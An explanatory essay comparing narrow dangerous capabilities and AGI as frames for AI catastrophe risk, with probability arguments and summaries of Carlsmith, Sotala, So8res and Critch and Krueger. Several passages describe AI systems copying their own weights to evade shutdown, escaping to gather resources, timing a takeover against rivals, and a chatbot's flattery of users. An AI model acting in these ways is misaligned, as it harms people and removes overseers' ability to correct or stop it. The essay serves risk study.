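# Whether AI Catastrophe Requires General Intelligence: Narrow Capability and AGI as Frames for Risk Analysis

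## Narrow AI, general AI and the risks in question

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Much of the writing on how AI could kill people on a vast scale, or end human control over the future, begins with the arrival of such a system and describes what would happen next. Some researchers think this is the wrong starting point, because a single dangerous skill, such as designing pathogens, might be enough to cause such a catastrophe and might appear in software that can do little else. Their opponents argue that breadth is itself the danger, because a system that plans and adapts across many fields can do things that are not predictable from a list of its separate skills.

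### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system is competent in only one field or a few related ones. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go at the level of the best professionals but can do nothing else. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a practical sign of narrowness is that a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the software when its task or setting changes a little.

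Generality comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a scale with five steps above zero. They put AlphaGo on the first step because it mastered one game and cannot transfer that skill even to a similar game. The second step covers systems that master a set of closely related tasks. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, fits this description. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, reaches the third step because it can translate, give advice and write code, which draw on different abilities. The fourth step covers most fields of human thought, and the fifth covers all of them. None of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated reached either of these steps.

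How broad a system is and how well it performs are separate questions. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems on a grid with one axis for each. It compares a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill. Breadth depends on whether the system performs at that level on a clearly scoped set of tasks or on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table gives some of the paper's placements, as of September 2023.

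| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent: at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
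| Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

The right-hand column shows only where general systems stood in one month, and the left-hand column matters more here. Stockfish already beat every human at chess, and AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins, while every general system was still at the lowest level. A system can therefore outperform every human at one task without being broadly capable. But chess and protein prediction are well-defined problems, and the grid gives no reason to think that the skills needed to cause mass harm can be separated as cleanly from general ability.

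Real systems are also hard to place on the grid. Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold as narrow, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists its successor, AlphaFold 3, as "general-purpose AI". The report uses that term for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and it includes AlphaFold 3 because biologists can adapt such models to other jobs, for instance from predicting the structure of proteins to predicting how proteins interact. All of those jobs lie within molecular biology, so a system that does only them still counts as narrow on the definition above. Tallies of the dangers of "narrow" and "general" AI will therefore differ between the two conventions.

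The meaning of AGI is even more contested. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists, described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. Different definitions can lead to very different conclusions about the same model. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that GPT-4 and its rivals were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks, but GPT-4 scores only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues'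 scale, where 100% means AGI. This disagreement makes it hard to use AGI as a warning sign, since people would need to know when it had been reached. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

A general superintelligence would go well past all of these bars. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of it as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Nobody has built one. McAleese illustrates the range of skills involved with an AI that tries to invent and deploy advanced nanotechnology. It might have to read and understand scientific papers, plan experiments and interpret the results, and model how other actors,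 including humans, would behave.

The leading language models lie somewhere between AlphaGo and that imagined extreme. They are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Yet Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, found that leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, and that a pop-up advertisement could derail an AI agent's whole task (an agent is a system that takes actions on its own, such as browsing or running code). Examples like these go out of date quickly. The unevenness is still relevant to risk, because the order in which systems acquire skills may matter. Morris and colleagues worry about a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong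 ethical reasoning.

### The harms at issue

A dangerous capability is a skill of an AI system that could contribute to mass harm, whatever else the system can do. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of a longer paper, Sotala concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and adds that other such capabilities no doubt exist.

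Sotala also defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. A pathogen that killed thirty million people and then died out would qualify, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI systems, because the systems do the work well and make money, until the systems make all the decisions. If people could never regain control, this would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

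Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what an AI would need to dominate the world completely. Sotala adds a lesser level, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk but not to achieve complete domination. He argues that even this could harm the long-run future, because a catastrophe could disrupt institutions and make long-term planning harder, and a second AI project that got out of control in such conditions might do much greater damage.

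Harm on either scale could come from misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause harm on purpose. Small-scale misuse is already common. Bengio and colleagues describe criminal groups and state-associated attackers who use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. Harm could also come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it in time. For example, an agent might copy itself to rented servers and keep working after its operators try to shut it down. Researchers have seen part of this in the laboratory, where a model was shown what were presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and copied them to new servers. Models of that period could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as getting past cloud providers' identity checks.

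Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for a more serious case, in which a system is outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. They also note that the two routes can overlap, since a person might deliberately instruct a system to escape human control. The distinction is still useful in a discussion of generality because a person who misuses an AI system supplies the aim and can supply some of the skills the software lacks. A system that acts against everyone's wishes has no such help unless it can deceive or persuade someone into giving it.

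### How AGI came to organise the debate

The founders of AI research in the 1950s and 1960s mostly sought human-like general intelligence, but until recently every AI system in practical use was narrow. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 article on military technologies. Legg and Goertzel began introducing it to computer scientists in 2001, and "narrow AI" became the standard name for its opposite. Morris and colleagues note that some people also use "AGI" to identify the point at which extreme risks begin, because they speculate that AGI systems might deceive people, accumulate resources, outwit humans in many domains or improve their own design.

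Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the worry an influential form, and Sotala boils its argument down to two steps:

1. An AGI could become superintelligent.
2. A superintelligence could take over the world.

The usual mechanism for the first step is self-improvement. An AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI and uses that skill to improve itself, which makes it better at the next round of improvement. In the classic story of the second step, the system escapes to the internet, secretly gathers influence and resources, and strikes once it can win.

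Sotala gives a reason why analysts focused on such an extreme case. If there is a plausible chance that one system could become about as powerful as a system can be, somebody has to work out how to prepare for it. The extreme case is also easier to reason about. A superintelligence is assumed to have whatever mental abilities a takeover requires, so analysts don't have to specify which abilities those are or how much of each is enough. They can't assume this of a less capable system, and the abilities it would need depend on circumstances. For example, how much skill in biological attack counts as a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are.

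The simplification has drawbacks. If the story is that a research group builds an AGI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over, critics can fairly say that each added detail makes the whole less likely. Analysts who look only at that story may also miss other routes to the same outcome. Sotala gives the example of an AGI that has only the abilities a takeover requires and is otherwise unremarkable. Such a system would be just as dangerous as a superintelligence without counting as one.

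Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, criticizes the focus on AGI for a different reason. Häggström, a mathematical statistician, thinks the central place of AGI in the literature has encouraged a picture in which engineers must first give machines every competence that people call common sense, one after another, and only then does dangerous self-improvement start. On that picture, each silly mistake by a machine looks like proof that the danger is remote. In one mistake that went viral, an automatic camera at a football match kept following a linesman's bald head instead of the ball. Häggström replies that a human who cites the camera as evidence of superiority has no better case than an AI that cites chess, since neither is better at everything. He would instead ask which range of abilities an AI must master before it can seize power from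 humans, and he guesses that the range includes building AI and using language. He rejects the demand for *every* human ability but leaves open whether a single one would be enough.

### The newcomer's question and the two lenses

robertskmiles (2022) invited questions from beginners in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with AI risk post. Stephen Clare asked why people talk about artificial general intelligence rather than something like advanced AI, when some of the risk scenarios do not seem to need a *generally* intelligent system.

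A user called plex agreed that some AI risks do not require generality, but argued that the potentially existential ones will likely involve fairly general capabilities, particularly the ability to automate innovation. Another user, jskatt, disagreed, noting that automated systems already help determine what people read, how they travel and whom they date. As people depend on them more, jskatt wrote, these systems will probably pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as screen time, and that do not quite match human flourishing. jskatt counted this among the likely existential risks, although it involves no general-purpose reasoning.

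Neither comment includes much evidence, and they disagree less than they seem to. Automating innovation is itself a capability, much broader than skill at one game and possibly much narrower than the full range of human thought, so plex's answer could support either way of organising the analysis.

Analysts can approach AI risk through a capability lens or an AGI lens. An analyst using the capability lens lists dangerous skills and looks for them in every system, broad or narrow. An analyst using the AGI lens starts with the prospect of general systems and asks how near they are and what they would do. Both would be alarmed by a general system that can design pathogens, but they disagree about how much its generality adds to the risk from that skill. The disagreement comes down to three questions. The first is whether one dangerous capability is enough for a catastrophe or mass harm takes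 a combination of skills. The second is whether the dangerous capability will arrive in a narrow system at all, or whether developers will in practice reach it by building general ones. The third is whether general systems behave in ways that nobody could predict from a list of their skills, such as switching to a method from another field when the first one fails.

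## The argument as a claim about probabilities

People who object to starting from AGI often argue that a general superintelligence would by definition be superhuman at every dangerous skill, but a system could have one of those skills without being general, so analysts should study the skill. Part of this argument follows from definitions, and part is a guess about the world. Writing it in symbols makes the two parts easier to distinguish.

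Let G mean that a general superintelligence exists by some date. Let N mean that by the same date some system has a dangerous capability k at a superhuman level, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer networks. Let C mean that a catastrophe has happened by then. P(G) is the probability of G, and likewise for N and C.

### What follows from the definitions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers "virtually all domains of interest". If pathogen design is one of those domains, every future that contains a general superintelligence also contains a system that is superhuman at pathogen design. So G implies N, and P(N) ≥ P(G) at every date, just as rain this week is at least as likely as rain this Tuesday. N also comes no later than G, though the two could arrive on the same day if the first system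 with the dangerous skill is a superintelligence.

The implication is slightly weaker than it looks, because both definitions allow exceptions. Bostrom wrote "virtually all", and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes a general superintelligence as better than humans at "almost any cognitive task". A superintelligence that was better than humans at everything except virology would satisfy both.

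The gap is bigger if "intelligence" means the ability to learn. Carlsmith complains that the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI confuses a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. Eric Drexler, in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, makes the same complaint about standard definitions of superintelligence. A system that could master any subject in a week might not yet know any virology, perhaps because its developers excluded it from the training data. In that case G would mean only that k was within easy reach.

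The standard for k also has to be human performance. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, argues that specialised systems will beat general ones in their own fields, because engineers can design the software and even the hardware around a single objective. The essay gives no reason to doubt that a superintelligence would beat every human virologist. But if N required a system to match the best possible specialised program, a superintelligence might not qualify.

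None of this works for human-level AGI. A system that matches a well-educated adult across most cognitive tasks need not be good at designing pathogens, since most well-educated adults aren't. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point about automated research: an AI that was only human-level would speed up progress no more than one extra human would. Human-level AGI could therefore arrive before any system has k at a superhuman level. The claim that the dangerous skill must come first "by definition" can apply only to superintelligence.

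### Where the risk lies

Because G implies N, every possible future belongs to exactly one of three cases. Either there is a general superintelligence, or some system has k but there is no general superintelligence, or no system has k. The total probability of catastrophe is the sum over these cases:

P(C) = P(G) × P(C | G) + P(N without G) × P(C | N without G) + P(no N) × P(C | no N)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(C | G) is the probability of catastrophe in futures with a general superintelligence. P(N without G) equals P(N) − P(G).

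The final term isn't zero. Sotala points out that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only human intelligence. An AI system that a government put in that position wouldn't need superhuman skill either. The term also includes catastrophes that come from some other capability or have nothing to do with AI.

For this sum, P(N) ≥ P(G) implies only that P(N without G) can't be negative. It doesn't measure how dangerous each kind of future is, so we can't use it to determine which kind accounts for most of the risk, or whether P(C | N) is greater than P(C | G). P(C | N) is the average probability of catastrophe across futures with a general superintelligence and futures with only N, weighted by how likely each kind is. It exceeds P(C | G) only if the futures with only N are more dangerous.

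Every catastrophe in a future with G is also a catastrophe in a future with N, so an analyst who looks at all the N futures leaves out none of the G futures. That is not enough reason to start from N, because an event can be early, likely and present in every G future and still be a poor guide to danger if most of the futures that contain it turn out fine. A superintelligence also implies the existence of computers, which are more probable still and arrived decades ago, but nobody thinks risk analysis should start from them.

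Timing does help the capability lens in one respect. More of the risk lies in N without G than in G whenever

P(C | G) ÷ P(C | N without G) < (P(N) − P(G)) ÷ P(G).

If P(N) is 0.5 and P(G) is 0.05 three years from now, the right-hand side is 9, so futures with G account for most of the risk only if catastrophe is more than nine times as likely in them as in futures with N but not G. If the figures are 0.9 and 0.6 thirty years from now, the right-hand side is 0.5, and futures with N but not G account for most of the risk only if catastrophe is more than twice as likely in them as in futures with G. The same analyst could therefore sensibly use the capability lens for the near term and the AGI lens for the long term.

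Using a long period can also count deaths under the wrong case. If an engineered pathogen killed a hundred million people in 2035 and a superintelligence arrived in 2045, a calculation for the whole period to 2050 would count those deaths under G, although the superintelligence had nothing to do with them. Calculating the sum year by year, and assigning each year to a case by what exists at its start, mostly avoids this.

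### Screening off

To get from "N is at least as likely as G" to "study the capability and ignore the generality", the argument needs another premise. Probability theorists have a name for the relation involved. A falling barometer is a sign of a coming storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm by looking at the barometer. The air pressure screens off the barometer. In the same way, capability screens off generality if, once we know that a system has the dangerous capability, learning that it is also general does not change the probability of catastrophe. In symbols:

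P(C | G) = P(C | N without G)

If this holds, the sum gets shorter:

P(C) = P(N) × P(C | N) + P(no N) × P(C | no N)

If the equation is true, G drops out, and an analyst can ignore general systems without error. If it is false, G keeps its own term, and leaving it out makes the estimate wrong by however much generality raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe. A superintelligence might find ways to cause harm that a pathogen-design program couldn't, but it might also design vaccines that help stop an outbreak.

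The equation is almost certainly false for any single capability, because a general superintelligence would have all the other dangerous skills too. Someone who knows that a system can design pathogens, and then learns that it is also superhuman at hacking and persuasion, has good reason to worry more. A proponent of the capability lens can easily account for this by replacing k with the whole list of dangerous skills. The question is then whether the full list screens off generality.

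The repair stops being informative if an analyst adds "learns whatever new skill the situation demands and combines it with the others" to the list. Screening off would then be true by construction, because the list would contain generality under another name. plex comes close to this by suggesting that what matters is the ability to automate innovation. The capability lens is distinctive only if people could test for each skill on the list separately, and generality adds nothing once the test results are known.

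Capability may also screen off generality for only some harms. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that expertise in one field is enough for a biological weapon, a damaging cyberattack or a dirty bomb, but it concedes that loss of control depends on AGI. It is consistent to hold that capability screens off generality for misuse but not for loss of control, though anyone who does still has to say how large each risk is before deciding which to address first.

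### Two senses of "narrow"

The word "narrow" often changes meaning partway through the argument. N is true if some system has *at least* capability k, whatever else it can do. A superintelligence makes N true, and so does a chatbot that writes poems, plans holidays and designs pathogens better than any virologist. But a narrow system, in the ordinary sense, has *only* k, or k and a few related skills. G doesn't imply that such a system exists, because developers might go straight to general systems and never build a specialised pathogen designer. The definitions also don't determine whether G is more likely than the existence of such a system.

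Transformer's article uses both senses. It starts with a bad actor who needs "just a model with powerful biological capabilities", which could be a model of any breadth. By the end it predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". It supports this forecast with the unevenness of AI progress so far. That is evidence, but unlike the inequality, the forecast could still turn out to be wrong. One of the article's own examples of harm involves a general-purpose model, OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o, whose flattery of its users may have played a part in several suicides.

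Real systems may often fall between the two senses. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* predicts that when an AI first reaches human level on every skill a task requires, it will already be far above human level on some of those skills and still below it on many unrelated ones. It also describes Go programs that could beat the best humans but had weaknesses that intermediate players could exploit once someone had found them. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala likewise says the capabilities that worry him could emerge anywhere between today's narrow AI and full superintelligence.

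The term "AGI" is just as ambiguous. *Set Sail For Fail?* still applies it to a system with the right mix of skills to compete with humans for resources, even if that system can't compose poetry or fold clothes. Other writers would call much the same system narrow, or at least not general. Two people can therefore agree about which machine is dangerous and still appear to disagree about whether catastrophe requires AGI.

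The two senses support different advice. The *at least* sense is enough to support "Study capability k wherever it occurs", which means regulators should test every system for the skill, including the largest general models. "Study narrow systems" needs the *only* sense. It also assumes that somebody will build specialised systems with the dangerous skill and that a good part of the risk will come from them. A government that followed this advice and monitored only specialised biology software would miss a general chatbot with the same ability.

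The case "N without G" can mislead in the same way, because G stands for superintelligence. A human-level AGI that is superhuman at hacking would count as N without G, even though it isn't narrow. Proving that most of the risk lies outside G would therefore not show that most of it comes from narrow systems.

### Two invented worlds

An example with invented numbers illustrates why screening off matters. Suppose that P(N) = 0.6 and P(G) = 0.3, so P(N without G) is also 0.3, and suppose for simplicity that catastrophe requires some system to have k. In World A, capability screens off generality, so once some system has k, the chance of catastrophe is 0.05 with or without a general superintelligence. In World B, once some system has k, the chance is 0.20 with a general superintelligence and 0.02 without one.

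The total risk in World A is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.03, and half of it comes from futures without a general superintelligence. In World B the total is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.066, and about 91% of it comes from futures with a general superintelligence. P(N) and P(G) are the same in both worlds, so an analyst can't use those two numbers alone to determine which world this is. In World B, N is more likely than G, but catastrophe is less likely given N, since P(C | N) is 0.11 and P(C | G) is 0.20.

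Suppose that a government can fund only one of two safety measures. Screening customers who order synthetic DNA, for example, might halve the risk of misuse, while better methods for controlling AI agents might halve any extra risk that only general systems pose. Suppose also that the risks from different routes to catastrophe add together, and that all the risk in World A comes from misuse. In World B, misuse contributes a risk of 0.02 in both kinds of future, and the remaining 0.18 of the 0.20 arises only with generality.

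| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk of catastrophe | 0.030 | 0.066 |
| Part due to misuse | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Part peculiar to general systems | 0 | 0.054 |
| Saved by halving misuse | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Saved by halving the risk peculiar to general systems | 0 | 0.027 |

The government should halve misuse in World A and work on general systems in World B. If it doesn't know which world it is in, it can weight each by its probability. Let q be the probability it gives World B. Halving misuse then reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.015 − 0.009q on average, and halving the risk peculiar to general systems reduces it by 0.027q. The two reductions are equal when q is about 0.42. With these numbers, a government that thought the two worlds equally likely would do better to work on general systems.

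Adding the routes together is a simplification. If misuse had a 0.02 chance of causing a catastrophe and the risks peculiar to generality had an independent 0.18 chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 0.196 rather than 0.20, a negligible difference. A more serious problem is that, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns, an intervention against one scenario can make another more likely. Restricting frontier models to governments and trusted companies, for example, might make misuse harder, but it would also concentrate power among them. A measure could then reduce the total risk by much less than the table suggests, or even increase it.

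### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

Estimates of AI risk differ partly because people combine the possible causes differently. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two kinds of model. In a conjunctive model, a disaster requires several conditions at once, so its probability is no higher than that of the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the probability is at least that of the most likely condition. Real disasters can have both structures, as when a disaster happens if X and Y are both true or if Z is true.

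Carlsmith's report, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known conjunctive model of AI risk. In it, he estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He breaks this claim into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
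| Building the relevant kind of AI system becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
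| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In a note from May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

AGI isn't one of the argument's premises, although the argument looks like a model of AGI risk. The systems in the first premise must make plans and understand what power would do for them, but they have to outperform the best humans only at *some* set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith says explicitly that this does not require human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI, and that many smaller systems working together could meet the condition. He set the bar low on purpose and accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument in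 four steps and likewise begins with systems that are "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk", without mentioning generality. Carlsmith's starting point is therefore closer to N with some extra conditions than to G.

Carlsmith's second premise also matters for choosing between the two frames. He gives it a 20% chance of being false, mostly because planning and awareness of power may not be very useful, even for tasks that seem to need them. He suggests that collections of specialised systems might then do most of the work. Multiplying that 20% by the 65% he gives the first premise yields a 13% chance that people could build the worrying systems but would have no strong incentive to. His calculation includes no risk from those futures, although a specialised system that was very good at designing pathogens might still be dangerous.

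Carlsmith deliberately leaves out misuse. He treats his estimate as a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, since those could happen without every premise being true. For example, systems that fall short of his starting condition might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two to cover such cases. His 5% is therefore an estimate of only part of P(C), and comparing it with an estimate of misuse can't show whether either is complete.

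The final probability also depends heavily on the values given to the premises. When Carlsmith put low and high values into every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes* reports that reviewers who used his framework reached answers that differed by a factor of about a million. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. He argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this wide. For example, if the risk were equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average would be 3.7%, but in two cases out of three the risk would be 1% or less. The average is still the right number for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because a one-in-three chance of a 10% risk is worth paying to reduce.

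More generally, splitting an argument into many premises may make the final probability too low. Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but Carlsmith admits that people find this hard to do. They may fail to imagine how different the world would look if the first four premises had come true, and so give the fifth too low a probability. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that every extra premise lowers the total. As a partial check, he also wrote the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Since he already had the first answer in mind, this is weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied to a critic that using fewer premises has its own danger, because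 people may not notice how many things a claim requires if nobody breaks it down.

So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, reverses the model by arguing that survival requires many things to go right. So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that at least one leading organisation must have enough time and a workable plan, researchers must solve the technical problem of making AI do what people want, and the organisation that builds the first AGI must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. Failure at any of these could be fatal. If three such steps were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, the chance of survival would be one in eight.

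The three steps aren't independent, as So8res acknowledges. A world competent enough to succeed at one is more likely to succeed at the others, and if all three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of survival would be 50%. He takes little comfort in this because he thinks humanity's general competence is low. He also concedes that the model isn't purely disjunctive, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

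The choice between "and" and "or" can't by itself explain the gap between 5% and 90%. Any list of things that must all go right can be rewritten as a list of things any of which could go wrong, with the same answer, so the content of the lists is what matters. A commenter called titotal objected that So8res treats it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise. Carlsmith does state such a premise and gives it only 40%, even after assuming a trillion dollars of damage. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied that human reasoning is much weaker than people suppose. He pointed out that only about a year passed between a Go program's first win against a professional and a professional's last win against the best program. Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise against itself as many times as needed, so it is weak evidence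 about a struggle for control of the world. Noema's article grants a general superintelligence for the sake of argument but takes the conjunctive view, describing checkpoints on any path from there to extinction.

If any one of several dangerous skills is enough for a catastrophe, the risk without general systems can be substantial even when each skill adds only a little. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, reasons this way about general AI and concludes that blocking one route is not enough when any of the others could be sufficient. If a catastrophe takes several skills together, screening off is likely to fail. Suppose that it takes three, that some system already has one of them, and that without a general superintelligence each of the other two is available with an independent probability of 0.3. The probability of having all three is then 9%. A general superintelligence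 would have all three, which alone makes catastrophe about eleven times as likely. But if a terrorist group already has the two missing skills, generality does not make catastrophe more likely.

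## The case for analysing dangerous capabilities

Sotala calls skills such as social manipulation, hacking and biological attack "crucial capabilities". He uses the term to answer a common criticism of superintelligence, which is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to have more of it than any human. Sotala replies that an AI would be dangerous even if it surpassed people only in the few dimensions of intelligence that matter for doing harm.

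The level of skill that counts as dangerous depends on the world's defences, so anyone analysing dangerous capabilities has to study those defences as well as AI systems. The threshold for danger may also change from one year to the next. People can also make up for skills that a system lacks. Sotala gives the example of an AI that officially only advises a company but has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. That AI could end up running the company without having to escape.

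Sotala's "major strategic advantage" covers some catastrophes that don't involve world domination. For example, an AI could destroy humanity and itself in the same attack. An AI might also attack long before it could be confident of winning. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 50% chance after another year of preparation, but there is a 90% chance that a rival AI will take over first. Waiting would reduce its chance to 5%, so it does better to act now. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many developers build AI systems that don't share human values and that reason in roughly this way. Several break loose and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

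The AIs in that scenario don't have to be superintelligent, but they aren't narrow in the ordinary sense either, because they have goals, think about their rivals and compare their chances of success if they act now or later. Even the otherwise unremarkable system that Sotala imagines taking over the world is an AGI. He makes a good case that catastrophe doesn't require superhuman skill in every field, but most of his examples still involve a fairly general system.

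### The substitution argument

The substitution argument is that a machine can get the same result as a person with a different mix of skills, so a list of the things it does worse than people may be a poor guide to what it can achieve. This is a reason to doubt the common view that serious danger begins with "human-level AI". When a chess program first beat the best human players, they probably still had a better feel for a position. The program won because it could search so many possible moves. The Go programs with the exploitable weakness are an even better example. They apparently failed at something like counting the stones needed to complete a loop, which most people would have thought a player needed to be able to do to beat a champion.

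If this is right, an AI's lack of a human skill is reassuring only if the threat depends on that skill. A program doesn't need emotions or a deep understanding of human experience to win at StarCraft, a war game, and it might not need them to win a real struggle for power. "Human level" is then a proxy for several thresholds that matter more, such as the ability to speed up AI research, to seize power or to transform the economy. Human-level AI would be enough to cross some of these thresholds, but may not be necessary. The proxy is good enough while AI is far from all of them, but becomes less useful as AI gets closer, because AI may cross them years apart.

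Human scientists need good taste in choosing which ideas to pursue because they have time for only a few. An AI system with poor taste might instead try every promising idea at once and keep the ones that worked. This can make up for missing abilities only to a point, because the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If humans still had to do a tenth of the work, AI could make research at most ten times faster, even if it did the rest instantly. A tenfold speedup would still be a very large change, and it would come before AI could replace human researchers.

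The Go example also supports the other side, because people found the weakness and used it to win. A system with superhuman skill at some kinds of attack and serious gaps elsewhere might likewise lose a long conflict with people who had time to study it. It would be more dangerous if a single attack, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, could do the damage before anyone had time to find the gaps. The substitution argument is therefore more convincing for sudden mass harm than for a lasting takeover.

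### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define a dangerous system by what it would do to the world, and leave open how intelligent it is. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would have two effects:

- It would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
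- No group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try.

The technology could be one program or many, built by people who were cooperating, competing or unaware of one another. A collection of narrow programs could therefore be prepotent even if none of them was dangerous alone.

Critch and Krueger think prepotence would probably lead to human extinction unless people took great care, although extinction isn't part of the definition. Humans need a particular range of temperatures, breathable air, liquid water and complex food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. A vast, unstoppable change might remove any one of the conditions humans need. There are many ways this could happen, though each is unlikely.

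Critch and Krueger prefer to look for "minimum viable existential risks" rather than start from superintelligence. These are more specific sets of capabilities that would be enough to threaten human survival, and the three candidates they suggest are technological autonomy, replication speed and social acumen. They argue that an AI could threaten human survival without all the skills in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and that his reasons for thinking a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to assume something close to a rational agent.

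Technological autonomy is the ability to do new science and engineering better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals working together. This ability is broad, and a system that had it would far exceed most definitions of AGI, except those that also require social or physical abilities. The example shows that a system could be extremely dangerous without being good at everything, which is a weaker claim than that generality is unnecessary.

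The best candidate for a narrow danger is replication speed. Critch and Krueger compare a self-copying AI to a virus that kills a large animal. The virus only has to solve a problem in one domain, getting past the immune system, and it can do this without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. The comparison works well for malicious software that spreads across existing computers, because a virus also uses machinery its host has built. It works less well for the case Critch and Krueger describe, in which machines consume the Earth's physical resources. Those machines would need many skills, because they would have to mine and refine materials and manufacture their own parts while people tried to stop them.

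Social acumen means the ability to manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger point to the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to Hitler's influential use of language at a time of political unrest. But Hitler also had a party, a police force, an army and ordinary human general intelligence. His example shows that words can help cause mass murder, but we can't infer from it whether a machine that was good only with words could do the same.

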